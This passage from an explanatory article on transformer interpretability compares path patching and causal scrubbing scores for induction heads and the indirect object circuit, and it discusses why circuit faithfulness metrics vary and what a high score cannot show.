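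All the replaced paths use the same counterfactual prompt. If three components normally hold the same value and a later component averages them, using a different prompt for each would give the later component a mixture unlike anything it normally receives.

### How much of induction the textbook account explains

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLPs. They used attention patterns to identify head 0.0 as a previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. Positional information enters only the queries and keys, so a head can't copy a position into the residual stream, which rules out induction by position arithmetic.

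The test used 100,000 passages of ordinary web text and measured the absolute change in the model's loss at every token. A score of 0 percent means an account does no better than ignoring the two induction heads, and 100 percent means it reproduces the original loss on every token.

In the textbook account, the query depends only on the embedding of the current token, the key only on the previous-token head, and the value only on the embedding of the token to be copied. The researchers tested the claim about each input with the other two inputs left intact, then tested all three claims together. After that, they added paths in three stages.

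| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Query alone | Key alone | Value alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 48.7% | 53.3% | 64.1% | 28.2% |
| Same-position paths through all first-layer heads added | 72.6% | 55.8% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| Prefixes of up to three tokens added | – | – | – | 55.2% |
| Token to be copied added to head 1.5's key | – | – | – | 73.5% |

The first addition came from noticing that several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position. These heads write transformed versions of the current token, which the induction heads evidently read along with the raw embedding. The algorithm barely changes, because the extra vectors still identify the same token, but the list of senders now includes all eight first-layer heads.

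The key hardly improved at that stage, which suggested that tokens further back mattered. Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads could be matching [X][A] instead of [A] alone. Allowing longer prefixes raised the score for query and key together from 52.5 to 59.5 percent. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well. The heads therefore do more than match one preceding token, although this improvement was the smallest of the three.

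To find what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens. In an article about a jazz musician, the restricted model did worse on words such as "Newport" that had already appeared. They propose that head 1.5 also does "parroting", in which it attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur, whatever the current token is, and copies them. Parroting requires the key to contain the identity of the token to be copied. In the textbook mechanism, that identity has almost no effect on attention.

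Results on two narrower sets of tokens support this explanation. Before the researchers added parroting, the account left 24 percent of the effect unexplained on tokens where induction is useful, but 54 percent on tokens where copying any earlier word is useful.

"Induction" is therefore still a fair description of much of what these heads do. But the two-head mechanism leaves most of their measured effect unexplained, and induction is not a full description of head 1.5. Even the final account leaves about a quarter of the effect unexplained.

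The 28.2 percent can't be read as the textbook mechanism's share of the contribution, because the three inputs interact. A slightly wrong query and a slightly wrong key can together ruin a match that would survive either error alone. The measure also counts improvements as errors. One text contained "Newport Folk" and later "Newport Jazz". At the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk". The restricted model gave "Jazz" a higher probability than the original did, and this still counted against the account.

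### Causal scrubbing

A set of paths specifies where information travels but not what it represents. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022, describes a stricter test that covers both. The researcher hypothesizes what each important component computes, then replaces its activation with one from any other input for which the hypothesized result is the same. Components hypothesized to be unimportant receive activations from random inputs.

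For example, suppose the hypothesis is that part of a network checks whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3. The method can replace that part's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both pass the check. It makes such replacements throughout the network in the same run, so a hypothesis with more specific claims is tested with more replacements. In a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, two pairs of claims recovered 88 and 84 percent of performance, but all three claims together recovered only 72 percent.

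*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies the approach to a two-layer model of the same design as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' model. It uses only texts ending in tokens after which induction often helps. The model's average loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the induction heads ran on another text. Each account's score is the share of this difference that it recovered.

| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Query | Key | Value | All |
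|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| First-layer heads added, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Last three tokens added to queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads left unrestricted for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads simplified, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The account that scores 91 percent, the highest score, leaves four heads unrestricted, so it doesn't specify what they contribute. Three of these heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. In the first layer, attending to another copy gives the same output as attending to the current token itself, so the last account treats these three heads as if they attended only to the current token. It scores 5 points lower but specifies much more about what the queries contain.

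The textbook account scored 35 percent in the scrubbing test and 28.2 percent in the path-patching test, but the figures aren't directly comparable. They cover different tokens, and the scrubbing figure compares average losses, so improvements on some tokens can offset damage on others. Both tests suggest that the account omits transformed copies of the current token and information from more than one preceding token.

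Both methods become slow in deep models because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of layers. An account of one receiver can stop at its direct inputs, which avoids most of this computation but doesn't test where the senders get their information.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their indirect object circuit with three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference after mean-ablating everything outside a set X. C∖K is the circuit with the heads in K removed.

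- **Faithfulness:** the circuit performs like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** the two remain similar under damage, so |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** every head v matters in some situation, so there is a K for which removing v from C∖K has a large effect.

They explain the criteria with a model that contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Suppose the logit difference is 3 when at least one circuit works and 0 otherwise. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful because it scores 3, the same as the full model. It is not complete, because removing C₁ from both leaves the proposed circuit empty, with a score of 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 3. The two circuits together are complete. They are also minimal, because removing a head from C₁ lowers the score from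 3 to 0 once C₂ has been removed, even though it has no effect while C₂ is intact.

The real circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 percent of the model's performance. Each of its 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of the original value in some test, so each matters at least a little.

Completeness was harder to establish. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tried only some. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small differences between the circuit and the model. A search that chose heads one at a time to maximize the difference found sets with differences of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the entire behaviour. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not interpret them.

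A simpler circuit of 13 heads shows why faithfulness is not enough. It left out the backup heads, the Negative Name Movers and the less clear heads, yet its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. When random sets or whole classes of heads were removed from both the model and the simpler circuit, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit was incomplete. The deliberate search for bad cases found similarly large differences for both circuits, so the full circuit is also incomplete, though less so.

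The same criteria can apply to the inputs of a single receiver, using its attention as the measure instead of the logit difference. A researcher could restrict the receiver's input to the claimed senders, then remove some of those senders from both the restricted and the full input. If the receiver then attends to the right token with the full input but not with the restricted one, the list is missing at least one sender.

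### Different scores for the same circuit

Variengien, one of the researchers who found the indirect object circuit, later tested it with a simple form of causal scrubbing. The circuit kept about 50 percent of the original logit difference when the test left all MLPs on its paths intact. It kept 22 percent in a stricter version that allowed only direct interactions between the heads inside the circuit. Results varied greatly between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 points.

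Variengien gives two likely reasons why the result fell below 87 percent. Counterfactual values do more damage here than averages, and the original test kept whole heads, including connections between them that were not part of the claimed circuit. Variengien concludes that the explanation is weaker than the 87 percent figure implied, but not enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* changed the details of the test one at a time:

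| Change to the test | Effect on the indirect object circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use counterfactual values instead of averages | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of specific ones | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that name the subject first | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

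The version closest to the original hypothesis, which replaced edges at specific token positions, had a median score well above 100 percent. Such a score means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour accurately either.

Even with two prompts, averaging the logit differences before computing a percentage can give a very different result from averaging each prompt's percentage. If the model's logit differences are 6 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 4 and 1.5, the circuit's average is 85 percent of the model's. But the circuit's percentages on the two prompts are 67 and 300, which average to 183. The study found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent, which can occur when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

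Testing edges instead of whole components raised the score in this case but lowered it in the copying task that Makou and colleagues studied, so no standard correction converts one kind of score into the other.

The choice of replacement value can determine which edges belong in the circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* illustrates this with a tiny transformer whose weights implement a known program, which calculates at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". One attention head uses only position information from the input. This information is the same on every prompt, so replacing it with a counterfactual value changes nothing, and the edge from the input to the head seems unnecessary. Zeroing that edge removes the position information and breaks the program.

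Both results are valid because the tests define the task differently. For the indirect object task, zero ablation tests both what makes the model output a name and how it chooses between names, while mean ablation tests only the choice. The study recommends testing a circuit in the form researchers specify it, so a claim about edges needs an edge-level test.

### What a high score cannot show

The proportion explained measures whether the claimed paths are sufficient, not whether they are all the paths the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical voters. With five voters, any three determine the result, so an account that names only three explains the full result even though it omits two real inputs. Similarly, when a receiver's attention is saturated, the proportion explained may not reveal that a sender is missing.

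Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If an account makes the logit difference 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the rest, its average is exactly right. Measuring the absolute error on each prompt prevents this, and reporting the worst cases shows whether the model uses a different mechanism on some prompts. Wang and colleagues' 87 percent figure compares averages, so it could hide such errors.

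Leaving out a harmful component can also make an account look better. Redwood Research points out that a model may have circuits that suppress a heuristic when it doesn't apply. On prompts where the heuristic always works, those circuits only reduce performance. Leaving them out can offset the effect of leaving out a useful component, so that neither omission shows in the score.

The score also depends on which loss counts as zero percent. If a model is usually right and very confident, giving it the wrong prompt produces a very large loss, and even a poor account recovers most of the difference. Suppose the loss is 0.1 normally and 10 on the wrong prompt. An account with a loss of 1 scores 91 percent, although guessing between two equally likely answers would give a loss of only 0.69. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing an account with simple guessing in such cases.

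Finally, no score supports a claim about prompts outside the test. A short list of heads can do very well on a narrow set of prompts. On the number-range prompts in GPT-2 small, two heads recovered 72.8 percent of the loss and eight recovered 98.0 percent, with the MLPs left intact, but those eight heads might explain very little on ordinary text. Wang and colleagues ran into this limit when they repeated the indirect object's name. The S-Inhibition heads also attended to that repetition, a pattern that appears in neither their original nor their counterfactual prompts.

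Similarly, causal scrubbing can't show which of two features a component represents if the two always occur together in the data. For example, a receiver that detects names would pass as a detector of capitalised words if every capitalised word in the test were a name.

A high score also doesn't show that every listed edge is needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applies formal tests to published circuits and finds that removing 20 percent of the edges from two of them had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

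### When a partial account is useful

It is unclear what score an account needs. In a comment published with the causal scrubbing work, one of its authors admitted not knowing how to interpret scores such as 20 or 50 percent. The author would have taken 95 percent as a sign that an explanation was basically correct, but the lower scores could come from an account that is mostly right or from one too incomplete to be useful. The author proposed judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as predicting inputs that make the model fail. Another commenter worried that causal scrubbing is too strict a test for calling something a circuit.

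A third commenter reported that an account of how small networks do modular arithmetic held up quite well under a similar test, so the low scores don't mean that every explanation fails. The author who proposed judging explanations by their uses later became more pessimistic, arguing that very faithful explanations of realistic models are infeasible and that the team was right to abandon this line of research because of the poor results.

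A partial account can still support a useful claim if the claim is no broader than the account. Variengien's best guess is that the indirect object circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing how GPT-2 small does the task, even though many other paths matter. The circuit also led to the correct prediction that repeating the indirect object would cause errors.

Missing paths matter most when a claim covers everything a head uses. If path patching shows that the S-Inhibition heads influence the Name Movers' queries, finding another sender later wouldn't make that result false, but it would disprove a claim that the S-Inhibition heads are the only source. It could also change the account of the algorithm if the new sender carries different information. In the induction test, accounting for transformed copies of the current token barely changed the described algorithm, while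 accounting for the inputs for parroting revealed a second one.
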